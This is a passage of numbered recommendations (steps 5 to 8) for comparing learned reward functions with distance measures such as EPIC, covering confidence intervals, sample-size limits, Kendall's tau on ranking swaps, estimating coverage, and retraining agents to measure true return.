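5. Give intervals that cover retraining as well as sampling, like those in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. Sample size sets a limit too. To have a 95% chance of seeing a type of transition at least once, one needs about 3 divided by its share of the data. With the 32,768 transitions that Gleave and colleagues used, anything rarer than about 1 in 11,000 may be missing.
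6. Report Kendall's tau for each pair of distributions and list the candidates that swap. A swap between two candidates with overlapping intervals means little. A swap between the top two with clearly separate intervals means that the data have not settled the choice.
7. Estimate K for the policies that matter. In small environments one can calculate it. In larger ones, a network trained to tell an agent's transitions from the evaluation data gives a rough estimate, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' method.
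8. Train new agents from scratch on the best two or three candidates, if that is affordable, and measure their true return. Gleave and colleagues recommend reporting EPIC in addition to such results, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* names reliance on distances in place of other checks as a main risk of these methods. Where the agent will face a changed environment, train and test it there as well.
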